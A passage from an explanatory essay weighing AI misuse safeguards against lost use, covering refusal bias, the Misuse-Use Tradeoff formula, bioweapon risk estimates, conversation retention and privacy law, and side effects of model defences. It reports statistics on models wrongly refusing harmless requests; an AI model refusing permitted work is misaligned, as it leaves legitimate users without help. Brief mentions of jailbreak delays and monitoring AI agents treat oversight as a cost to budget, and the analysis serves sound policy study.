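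Under trusted access programmes, researchers whom the developer approves can avoid these refusals. But vetting tends to favour large institutions, even when nobody intends it to. If checking an applicant costs $1,000, vetting a university with 500 researchers costs $2 per researcher, while vetting an independent researcher costs the full $1,000. The university can also supply an ethics board, a security team and someone to fill in the forms. A student or a small laboratory in a poorer country may have none of these, even if their work is harmless.

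Kembery and Reed warn that overly strict access could most affect people from particular socioeconomic backgrounds, but they give no figures on who gets turned away. Some exclusions are written into the rules. For example, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations. To measure other exclusions, a developer would have to publish applications, acceptances and waiting times by country and type of employer. Even those figures would omit people who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

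Unequal access may also slow improvements to the ordinary safeguards. Once the largest laboratories have a less restricted model, they have little reason to complain about false positives on the public one, and the people still affected have less influence over the developer.

### Protection for groups that face abuse

Removing safeguards would also affect people unequally. Suppose users ask a model for 1,000 abusive messages about a minority and 10 about the majority, and the model refuses 90 per cent of both. Without the refusals, it would write 900 more abusive messages about the minority and nine more about the majority. Most of the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses might also come from that minority, so its members could reasonably want a more accurate safeguard rather than none.

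Existing safeguards protect some groups better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that whether a model refuses an abusive request depends partly on the group targeted. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports weaker protection against abuse aimed at disabled people. In Wang and Song's test, one model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The models often described a statement about women as personal dislike but identified the same words about another group as hate.

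Safeguards may also reduce some differences in how models treat their users. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. The uncensored version was only about 1 per cent less accurate, but its explanations scored 11 per cent higher for reading ease, meaning it simplified its language even more for these users. A test of one small model is weak evidence about safeguards in general.

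### Thresholds, better data and appeals

A developer could set a different classifier threshold for each group. In the opening example, raising the threshold for dialect requests might cut their false positive rate from 4 to 0.1 per cent. But the classifier might then catch only 70 per cent of malicious dialect requests instead of 95 per cent, and attackers could write in the dialect to improve their chances. Thresholds by language are fairly easy to apply because the request reveals the language, but to set thresholds by race or nationality, the developer would have to ask users for personal information or guess it.

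The developer could also close the gap by raising the share of standard English requests it wrongly flags to 4 per cent, the same as for dialect. This would wrongly block about 37,000 more requests without helping dialect speakers, so the gap is useful only alongside the two rates.

Better training data can reduce both kinds of error, but producing it takes work. Sap and colleagues propose making labellers aware of a tweet's dialect and its author's likely race before they rate it. Developers can also add harmless comments that mention the affected groups to the training data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that such efforts reduced but did not eliminate the bias of Google's toxicity classifier against words like "gay".

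Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) automated much of the work for languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Their system removes the dangerous words from a harmful request, translates the remaining template and fills the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. They trained several small models on examples in 44 languages and tested them on separate requests in up to 60. The table gives percentages before and after training.

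| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

All three models became safer but worse at mathematics. Only Apertus refused fewer harmless requests. The refusal figures may be too high, because human experts agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels they checked. More label checks by native speakers would help, but the researchers note that recruiting them for such sensitive work is slow and expensive.

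Writing clearer instructions is cheaper than collecting new data, but it doesn't always work. Wang and Song gave their classifiers a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex, and the models still missed more hate against women. One model also began to miss hate against immigrants, whom the definition left out.

Appeals let a person correct a wrongful block without waiting for a better classifier. Reviewers need to know the language or dialect, and they also have to handle appeals from attackers. The people wrongly blocked most often may also be the least likely to appeal. Suppose 20 per cent of the wrongly blocked standard English users in the opening example appeal successfully, but only 5 per cent of the dialect speakers do. The false positive rates fall to 0.08 and 3.8 per cent respectively, so dialect speakers go from 40 times as likely to be wrongly blocked to nearly 48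 times.

A developer could reduce this problem by accepting appeals in the user's own language and by reviewing a random sample of blocks from each language, whether or not anyone complained. The developer could also use each corrected block as a real example of harmless speech when training the next classifier.

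## Setting lost use against prevented misuse

A safeguard that wrongly blocks thousands of people can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Anderljung and Hazell propose a formula for weighing the two, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the harm of all the misuses with the value of all the legitimate uses, before anyone intervenes:

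Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Both averages include effects on other people, so the value of a vaccine researcher's request includes some of the benefit to patients. The Targetedness Ratio describes the safeguard:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses it flags ÷ % of uses it flags) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

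The effect is the fraction of the harm or value that disappears when the safeguard flags a request. It is 1 if the user gets no answer and cannot get one elsewhere, and less than 1 if a weaker model answers instead.

The harm prevented is the number of misuses, times the average harm, times the share flagged, times the effect. The value lost is the same calculation for legitimate uses, with average value in place of average harm. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a score above 1 means that the harm the safeguard prevents is greater than the legitimate value lost.

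Anderljung and Hazell's written definition of targetedness is the inverse of their equation. In the text, they divide the percentage fall in use value by the percentage fall in harm, which would give better filters lower scores. They presumably meant the equation, since elsewhere they treat a high Targetedness Ratio as desirable.

### A precise filter and a broad one

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are misuses. An average legitimate use is worth $1 and an average misuse does $50,000 of harm. The misuses then do $5 million of harm and the legitimate uses are worth about $10 million, so the Value Ratio is about 0.5.

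A precise filter catches 95 per cent of misuses and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of uses. Its Targetedness Ratio is 95 ÷ 0.05 = 1,900, and its overall score is about 950. As in the earlier example with the same error rates, about 98 per cent of its flags are wrong, but that matters little here because the harm from one misuse equals the benefit from 50,000 uses.

A broad filter that catches 99 per cent of misuses but flags 60 per cent of uses scores only about 0.8. The developer could soften it by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology questions sent to Fable 5. If that fallback removes 80 per cent of the harm but only 20 per cent of the use value, the score rises fourfold, to about 3.3.

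| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Use value lost | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter | $4,750,000 | $5,000 | 950 | $4,745,000 |
| Precise filter with fallback | $3,800,000 | $1,000 | 3,800 | $3,799,000 |
| Broad filter | $4,950,000 | $6,000,000 | 0.8 | −$1,050,000 |
| Broad filter with fallback | $3,960,000 | $1,200,000 | 3.3 | $2,760,000 |

The broad filter with a fallback passes the test by scoring above 1, but the precise filter prevents more harm and blocks less legitimate use. A developer who adopted the broad filter because it passed would give up almost $2 million.

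Choosing the highest score doesn't work either. Adding the fallback to the precise filter quadruples its score, but lets through an extra $950,000 of harm to save legitimate users $4,000. The White House's *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance for US regulators, quotes an executive order directing agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits (benefits minus costs). *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis* warns against using ratios to make this choice and recommends showing the additional net benefit of each stricter option.

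Comparing options at the margin means asking what each increase in strictness adds. Without fallbacks, moving from the precise filter to the broad one stops four more misuses, which prevents another $200,000 of harm, but it also loses about $6 million more of legitimate use. The extra strictness therefore prevents three cents of harm for every dollar of legitimate use lost, which is much worse than the broad filter's overall score of 0.8. The overall score is higher because nearly all of the broad filter's benefit comes from stopping misuses that the precise filter would also have stopped.

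### Costs missing from the formula

The formula includes lost use but omits other losses, such as money and privacy. Suppose the precise filter works only if the developer stores everyone's conversations, and users would value the lost privacy at $4.8 million, or 48 cents per request. The filter would still score 950, even though the privacy loss is slightly larger than the $4.75 million of harm it prevents and the developer would do better without it. Adding the privacy loss to the bottom of the fraction would lower the score to 0.99, but this requires estimating the dollar value of privacy.

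A low score can also mislead if some of the benefits have no price. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, on how the British government appraises its spending, rejects arbitrary thresholds and says a benefit-cost ratio below one isn't automatically poor value for money.

Using overall averages can also distort the score. If the 5,000 wrongful blocks fall on biologists whose requests are worth $1,000 each, the precise filter destroys $5 million of value rather than $5,000, and its score drops from 950 to 0.95. The calculation should therefore use the average value of the requests that the filter blocks. Similarly, a filter that catches 95 clumsy attackers but misses the five most skilled ones may prevent far less than 95 per cent of the harm.

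### When the harm could be catastrophic

For some misuses, such as attempts to make a biological weapon, the average harm comes almost entirely from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage, an average of $50,000 per misuse implies a chance of one in 20 million, which is too small for anyone to measure. The next table varies only the average harm per misuse in the example.

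| Average harm per misuse | Implied chance of a $1 trillion loss | Precise filter's score | Broad filter's score | Harm prevented per dollar lost in moving from precise to broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 200 million | 95 | 0.08 | $0.003 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 20 million | 950 | 0.8 | $0.03 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 2 million | 9,500 | 8.3 | $0.33 |
| $5 million | 1 in 200,000 | 95,000 | 83 | $3.30 |

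The broad filter is worthwhile if preventing a misuse is worth more than about $61,000, and it is better than the precise filter above about $1.5 million. So two people who disagree only about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two million or one in 200,000 should choose different filters. But both should prefer the precise filter to none, since it is worthwhile above about $53 per misuse, and the case for a safeguard generally depends less on guesses about catastrophe the more precise the safeguard is.

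Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to narrow down the guess for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

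Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by the US government, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year. Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion.

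Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimate, and their median figures were broadly similar to Righetti's. But the experts' figures imply a much smaller benefit from safeguards, which can only prevent the deaths that AI adds. The experts' median rose from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, an increase of 2,000, compared with 12,000 in Righetti's estimate. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the added deaths but cost $20 billion a year in lost research. It would clearly be worthwhile on Righetti's figures, where the benefit would be about $50 billion, but clearly not on the experts', where it would be about $9 billion.

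Both figures may also be too low for weighing costs and benefits. They are medians, but the calculation should use the mean, which a few very bad outcomes can raise well above the median. In 5 per cent of Righetti's simulations, deaths exceeded 300,000 a year. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, as such estimates often do, the mean would be roughly four times the median.

More evidence helps only somewhat. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to estimate the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. A quarter said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap.

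The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 per cent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The forecasters had expected 27 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. Their views moved closer together, but their median estimate of the risk fell only to 0.2 per cent.

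The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models could help a novice. Other evidence had surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. Most participants in an earlier survey thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

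The median expert in that survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and governments made DNA suppliers screen their orders. On these figures, the combined measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But to judge the restrictions on AI, a developer needs to know how much they would add if the screening were already in place, and that can't be worked out from the combined figure.

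### Harm that would happen anyway

The top of the fraction should include only harm that the safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. It estimates this risk without the AI model, with an unguarded model and with a guarded one.

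Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed without the model, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If 5 per cent succeed with the unguarded model and 2 per cent with the guarded one, the expected damage rises to $500 million with the unguarded model and $200 million with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore prevent $300 million of expected damage a year. Of the $200 million that remains, the guarded model adds $100 million, and the other $100 million would be there without the model.

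In this approach, safeguards work by taking up an attacker's time. Say an attacker needs 40 days of help from an unguarded model, and testers find that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days. With the safeguards, the attacker has the same chance of success after 60 days as after 40 days without them, and anyone unwilling to spend 60 days gives up. A safeguard can therefore prevent harm even if a determined person can eventually beat it.

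Clymer and colleagues warn that the inputs are highly uncertain. Developers can allow for that by assuming the worst, but doing so at every step may overstate the risk and burden them and their users for little benefit.

Other AI models create the same problem on a larger scale. If half of the attackers stopped by the precise filter do the same harm with another company's model, the filter prevents $2.4 million of harm instead of $4.75 million, while legitimate users lose as much as before. The filter's score stays at 475. The broad filter with a fallback has a smaller margin and fails once about 70 per cent of attackers switch.

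Legitimate users may switch as well, in which case they lose less, so the balance depends on which group can switch more easily. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer deciding whether to release its weights. In the main example, skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, perhaps by theft or from a foreign developer, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years, so withholding the model delays the defenders longer. But it also stops opportunists, who have little chance of getting a substitute on their own, and that alone can justify withholding.

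Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access did best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent when the assumptions varied over a narrower range and rose to 32 per cent over a wider one. These figures mostly show how much the result depends on the inputs, few of which anyone has measured. They are not probabilities that controlled access is the right policy.

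Substitution can also hide the value of safeguards that work in combination. If attackers can use either of two equally good models, blocking a request on only one prevents almost nothing, as each company can fairly point out, but blocking it on both might prevent a great deal. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small additions to risk can accumulate. If each new model is only 5 per cent more dangerous than the best alternative, the danger doubles after about 15 releases.

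### When to restrict what a model can do

Anderljung and Hazell don't calculate a score for any real safeguard and call for research to produce such estimates. In the meantime, they rely on the three conditions mentioned earlier: later-stage measures are too weak, the potential harm is large, and a targeted method exists. Their abstract joins the conditions with "and", but the paper's body treats them more loosely, as factors that strengthen the case.

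Judging whether later measures are too weak again means comparing options at the margin. A restriction on a model may prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks and still be a mistake if a spam filter would prevent the same harm with fewer drawbacks. The paper's example of inadequate later measures is nuclear weapons. Missile defences may make confrontation more likely and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who gets the weapons at all.

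Large harm can justify a restriction in two ways. Some tools do more harm than good, such as DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothes in photographs, so little is lost if a blunt restriction makes them useless. Other tools are very valuable but could cause a disaster, such as the drug-discovery program that produced thousands of toxic molecules. The size of the possible harm is then a reason to spend more on designing a precise safeguard instead of accepting a broad one.

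Some measures barely affect legitimate use. For example, a developer can put an invisible mark in the images its model generates, which lets social media companies label them and investigators trace them without stopping anyone from making images.

Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular victim, is a harder case because the text looks ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out about phishing emails. Even detecting that AI wrote a message was difficult when Anderljung and Hazell were writing. OpenAI's classifier at the time caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, a ratio of about 2.9, compared with 1,900 for the precise filter in the example. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective defences against phishing may be those that protect the recipient's inbox.

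### Adapting society instead

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues develop this idea into a general approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They assume that certain people have an AI ability and look for ways to reduce the resulting harm. One reason is that restrictions get harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Governments can supervise a few large developers, but supervising thousands of small ones would be impractical and intrusive.

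"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. For example, international agreements on prosecuting AI-enabled attacks on power grids might deter a terrorist group from trying one. If the group tries anyway, AI tools that find and repair software flaws might keep it out. If it gets in, backup generators can keep hospitals running.

In the formula, adaptation mostly lowers the average harm of a misuse. Suppose it cuts that harm from $50,000 to $10,000. Total harm then falls from $5 million to $1 million without blocking any requests, whichever model the attackers use. The broad filter with a fallback now scores about 0.7 instead of 3.3, so the developer should drop it. The precise filter still scores 190 and is worth keeping. Good adaptation can therefore make broad restrictions unnecessary, which benefits the scientists and defenders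 they would have blocked.

As with other measures outside the model, the costs of adaptation fall on people other than the developer, such as hospitals that pay for generators and software updates. Some adaptations also reduce privacy or convenience, for example by making people prove they are human before opening a social media account. In the example, adaptation is worthwhile only if these costs and losses total less than the $4 million of harm it prevents.

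Adaptation can also be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond. Some harms are permanent, so society can't always wait to learn from the first disaster, and addressing others requires countries to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues stress that adaptation doesn't guarantee safety and should not replace restrictions on dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current adaptation efforts as "uneven and largely untested", so a developer can't yet assume that society will cope with the harms its safeguards fail to prevent.

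Restrictions can give people time to adapt, which is why Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing powerful models in stages. Commey calculates how likely a defender with early access is to install its protection before attackers get a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would hardly improve on that. If defenders took about five months on average, the same head start would work 38 per cent of the time.

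## Comparing costs that have no common unit

Storing every conversation for 30 days costs a developer money and reduces its users' privacy. It can also be unfair, since a large bank can negotiate an exemption that a student can't, and it leaves one company holding records that a government might demand. The Misuse-Use formula can include these losses only after somebody has assigned them dollar values. Courts, regulators and philosophers have faced the same difficulty with coal mines, police interrogations and telephone records, and a developer would make different decisions depending on which of their answers it followed.

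A hypothetical company with 20 million users is choosing between two designs. Full retention stores everyone's conversations for 30 days. Targeted retention stores only conversations from accounts that a classifier has already flagged.

| | Full retention | Targeted retention |
|---|---|---|
| People whose conversations the company stores | 20 million | 400,000 |
| Harm prevented per year | $30 million | $24 million |
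| Expense to the company per year | $5 million | $1 million |
| Net benefit before counting privacy | $25 million | $23 million |

### Cost-benefit analysis with a list of unpriced effects

US agencies analyse proposed regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. An agency puts a dollar value on the effects it can price. It counts others in their own units, such as the number of people affected, then lists the rest and says which matter most. If the unpriced effects look important, the agency works out how large they would have to be to cancel the net benefit, which is called break-even analysis.

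These instructions come from the 2003 version of the circular, which is in force again. In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Full retention breaks even if the average user values the lost privacy at $1.25 a year, which is $25 million divided by 20 million people. But the company could choose targeted retention instead. Moving from targeted to full retention adds only $2 million of net benefit and exposes another 19.6 million people, so it is worthwhile only if they value their privacy at less than about 10 cents each on average. Many users would pay more than that to keep a month of conversations off a company's computers, and a lawyer or a patient might pay much more. Cost-benefit analysis therefore probably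 favours targeted retention.

Critics of the method worry that decision-makers will read the dollar figures and skip the list. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, describe a recent American case that supports this concern. For a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting numbers on health benefits because they were too uncertain. It still reported costs and savings to businesses in dollars, but described early deaths and hospital visits only in words. Fraas and colleagues expect this to make health less prominent in decisions. An AI developer could do the same by reporting its exact computing costs and mentioning privacy only briefly.

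Fraas and colleagues blame the missing numbers rather than the method, and want Congress to have an independent body estimate the effects of major rules. Break-even analysis also helps, because it doesn't require knowing what privacy is worth. It shows that choosing full retention implies a value of less than 10 cents per person, and anyone who finds that figure absurd can object.

The restored circular has limited influence because the same executive order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from the repeals. Fraas and colleagues argue that agencies in effect compare a new rule's costs with those savings instead of with its benefits. A safety rule that would prevent enormous harm could still fail this test, because the prevented harm doesn't count towards the offset.

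### Gross disproportion in British law

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people from harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported mine roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

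An employer must therefore keep adding precautions past the point where another pound spent prevents less than a pound of harm. How far past it is a matter of judgment. British nuclear regulators have started from a ratio of cost to benefit of up to three for risks to workers, and of two to ten for risks to the public. An employer who is prosecuted must prove under the Act that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

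Suppose each user values the lost privacy at 50 cents a year. Moving from targeted to full retention then costs $4 million in money and $9.8 million in privacy, a total of $13.8 million, to prevent another $6 million of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects that. With a factor of three, the company would have to accept any sacrifice up to $18 million, so it would have to store everyone's conversations. (The Act covers health and safety at work, so this only borrows its rule. A real company would also have to obey data protection law.)

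An economist would object that spending $3 to prevent $1 of harm wastes money that could have prevented more harm elsewhere. Defenders of the rule reply that the company creating a risk usually knows the most about it and profits from a low estimate, so the law should err on the side of safety. That is a good reply when the company bears the sacrifice. With full retention, users bear most of it, and erring on the side of safety makes them give up more privacy to reduce a risk they didn't create.

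Asquith's wording makes this worse because he meant the mine owner's money, time and trouble. If the company counts only its own $4 million, full retention passes even without a factor of three, and users would bear the greatest burden of a rule meant to be hard on companies.

### Proportionality in European law

Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets governments limit most rights, including privacy, if a law authorises the limit and the limit leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary for that aim. Courts usually check first that the aim is legitimate, then that the measure helps to achieve it, and then that no less intrusive measure would achieve it. They weigh the benefit against the burden on the right only if the measure passes these tests.

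The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test to something close to full retention. A directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the court struck the directive down, partly because it covered people with no link, even a remote one, to serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed a government to order general retention for a limited time if the country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable.

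Full retention would be hard to justify under this reasoning, since almost none of the 20 million users is linked to misuse. It also stores what people wrote, which is more revealing than a list of calls. But 30 days is much shorter than six months, and chatbot users can leave more easily than telephone customers can. The rulings also concern government orders. A company that stores conversations on its own initiative is subject mainly to the EU's data protection regulation, which often requires a similar test of necessity and balance.

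The company could argue that targeted retention isn't a full substitute because it prevents only 80 per cent as much harm. A court would then weigh the remaining $6 million of harm against the privacy of 19.6 million people, and would probably prefer the targeted design. Anthropic has a better argument for its own rule than this hypothetical company does, because it applies the rule only to its most capable models. But Anthropic also offers to let eligible businesses keep the records themselves, so a less intrusive design exists for at least some customers.

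Sceptics say, with some justification, that the final weighing has the same problem as any other comparison without a common unit, and that judges simply hide their preferences in it. But the earlier steps need no common unit, and many bad measures fail there. If targeted retention prevented just as much harm as full retention, a court could reject full retention without deciding what privacy is worth, because targeted retention would be at least as good in every respect.

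### Rights that no benefit can buy off

Under all three methods, a large enough benefit can justify the loss. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are instead "side constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, you may not violate one person's right even to prevent somebody else from committing five similar violations.

Some human rights law has this form. In 2002 German police threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. They hoped the boy was alive, but he was already dead. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which the European Convention forbids in all circumstances, even to save a life.

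Privacy is not absolute in this sense, since the same convention lets governments limit it for purposes such as preventing crime. EU law comes closer to making it absolute because it protects the essence of a right. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice said that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of privacy. A developer that stored conversations and let the police search them freely would be giving very similar access.

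Whether full retention is acceptable to a supporter of absolute limits depends on how they define the right to privacy. If people have a right not to have companies store their private conversations without their free consent, full retention without that consent is wrong however much harm it prevents. If they only have a right not to have another person read those conversations without good grounds for suspicion, automated scanning is permissible, and the remaining question is how reliable the flags are. Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare, so even targeted retention might violate this right. Consent could make either design acceptable, but only if users have a decent alternative.

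Firm limits are hard to defend when keeping to them could allow a catastrophe. Refusing to read one innocent person's conversation seems monstrous if reading it would prevent a million deaths, and Nozick left open whether rights give way to avoid a moral horror. Supporters of firm limits can answer that a government never knows for certain that it would prevent those deaths. It has only an estimate, and the forecasters who assessed the risk of an engineered outbreak differed 200-fold. If any sufficiently frightening estimate could override a right, the right would give people little protection from frightened officials.

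### Why the verdicts differ

At 50 cents of lost privacy per user, the four approaches give the hypothetical company different answers.

| Approach | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Targeted retention | The extra $6 million of harm prevented costs $13.8 million |
| Gross disproportion, factor of three | Full retention | $13.8 million is only 2.3 times $6 million |
| Proportionality | Probably targeted retention | Full retention covers millions of people with no link to misuse |
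| Rights as limits | Targeted retention or neither | The answer depends on whether the right covers storage or only reading |

If both designs prevented 100 times as much harm, the extra harm prevented by full retention would rise to $600 million. Cost-benefit analysis would then favor full retention, and the British rule would require it even more clearly. A European court might accept it for a limited period if the danger amounted to a threat to national security. Someone who believes people have a right not to have their data stored would still reject it.

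People may agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree about it. Better measurement can settle a dispute between two people who both use cost-benefit analysis, but not a dispute between one of them and someone who thinks the safeguard violates a right.

Fairness and the dispersal of power are even harder to include in a cost-benefit analysis than privacy. A company could reduce the total loss of privacy by exempting its 1,000 largest customers from full retention, but students and small clinics would then bear all of the remaining loss. This would count as an improvement unless the analyst reported each group separately. As for power, one company's archive may do no damage for years and then do a lot if a hostile government seizes it. That loss belongs on the list of unpriced effects, with a description of the events that would cause it.

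### When a defence against one risk worsens another

These rules are easiest to apply when the analyst can look at a measure's costs one at a time, which may not be possible when a defence changes the model itself. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models that other researchers had already modified with 12 kinds of defence. Five models had defences meant to improve safety, four to reduce bias and five to protect privacy. The study compared each model with its unmodified original on nine tests, three each for safety, bias and privacy, running each test five times.

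The table gives some of the largest side effects, as percentage changes from the original model.

| Defence | Intended to reduce | Side effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, on a Mistral model | Harmful answers | Leaks of real email addresses | +52% |
| Editing the weights of Llama 2 7B | Gender stereotypes | Harmful requests answered | +72% |
| Training on preferred answers, on a Mistral model | Gender bias | Leaks of real email addresses | +71% |
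| Differential privacy, on Llama 2 | Memorised personal data | Harmful requests answered | +45% |
| Safety training, on Alpaca 7B | Harmful answers | Requests for private information answered | −83% |

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. To test for leaks, the researchers used public emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which appear in much training data. They gave the model a person's name and the start of a sentence about that person's email address, and counted how often it completed the address correctly.

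The results include 84 effects of defences on risks they were not meant to change. Fifty-three were statistically significant increases in risk, ten were significant decreases, and 21 were too small or variable to count as either. Defences against bias had the most consistent side effects. All four made privacy worse on all three privacy tests and made the model answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

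Some safety defences also made the damage harder to detect, because someone who tested only refusals would have concluded that privacy had improved. Alpaca's safety training greatly reduced its answers to direct requests for private information, yet the model leaked 3 per cent more email addresses. A Zephyr model treated with RMU, the unlearning technique that scrambles a model's activations, answered 37 per cent fewer such requests but leaked 27 per cent more addresses.

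Percentage changes can make these effects look bigger than they are. A 71 per cent rise could mean going from seven leaked addresses to 12, or from 700 to 1,200. The significance tests are also lenient, and one "significant" change was less than 1 per cent. Running the same questions five times shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but gives little evidence of whether the result would hold for different questions.

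To explain the side effects, Meng and colleagues looked for individual neurons that affect two risks in opposite directions. Using 100 prompts for each of three risks, they gradually raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and measured how much this changed the probability of a risky answer. They kept the neurons with the greatest influence, roughly one in a thousand. In one Mistral model, about 458 neurons mattered for bias. Twenty-six neurons, which the researchers call "conflict-entangled", had opposite effects on bias and leaks, so a change that reduced one would increase the other.

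After a defence was applied, the activations of these neurons mostly moved in the direction that matched the change in the model's behaviour. For safety defences, they did so in four of five models for both bias and privacy. If each match were a coin toss, four or more matches out of five would occur about 19 per cent of the time, so either result alone is only suggestive. A stronger test would be to repeat the training with those neurons frozen and see whether the side effects disappear. The paper proposes something similar as a future defence.

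The models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now old, and Meng and colleagues left out filters that run outside the model. Their results therefore don't show that a safety classifier or 30 days of storage would worsen bias. But the costs of those measures interact too. Deleting stored conversations sooner, for example, protects privacy but makes wrongful blocks harder to correct. An analyst who estimates the costs of each safeguard separately and adds them up may get the wrong total.

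### How much usefulness a developer will give up

In practice, the developer usually chooses the safeguards and gives the most weight to its own losses. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way to think about this choice, in which the developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and allocates this "safety budget" to the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent safeguards that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

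Suppose a developer will accept a 5 per cent slowdown in its work. Monitoring its AI agents would slow work by 2 per cent and prevent ten incidents a year. A second review of sensitive code would slow it by 3 per cent and prevent nine, and a lengthy public safety report would slow it by 4 per cent and prevent two. The efficient choice is to monitor and review, which would prevent 19 incidents a year.

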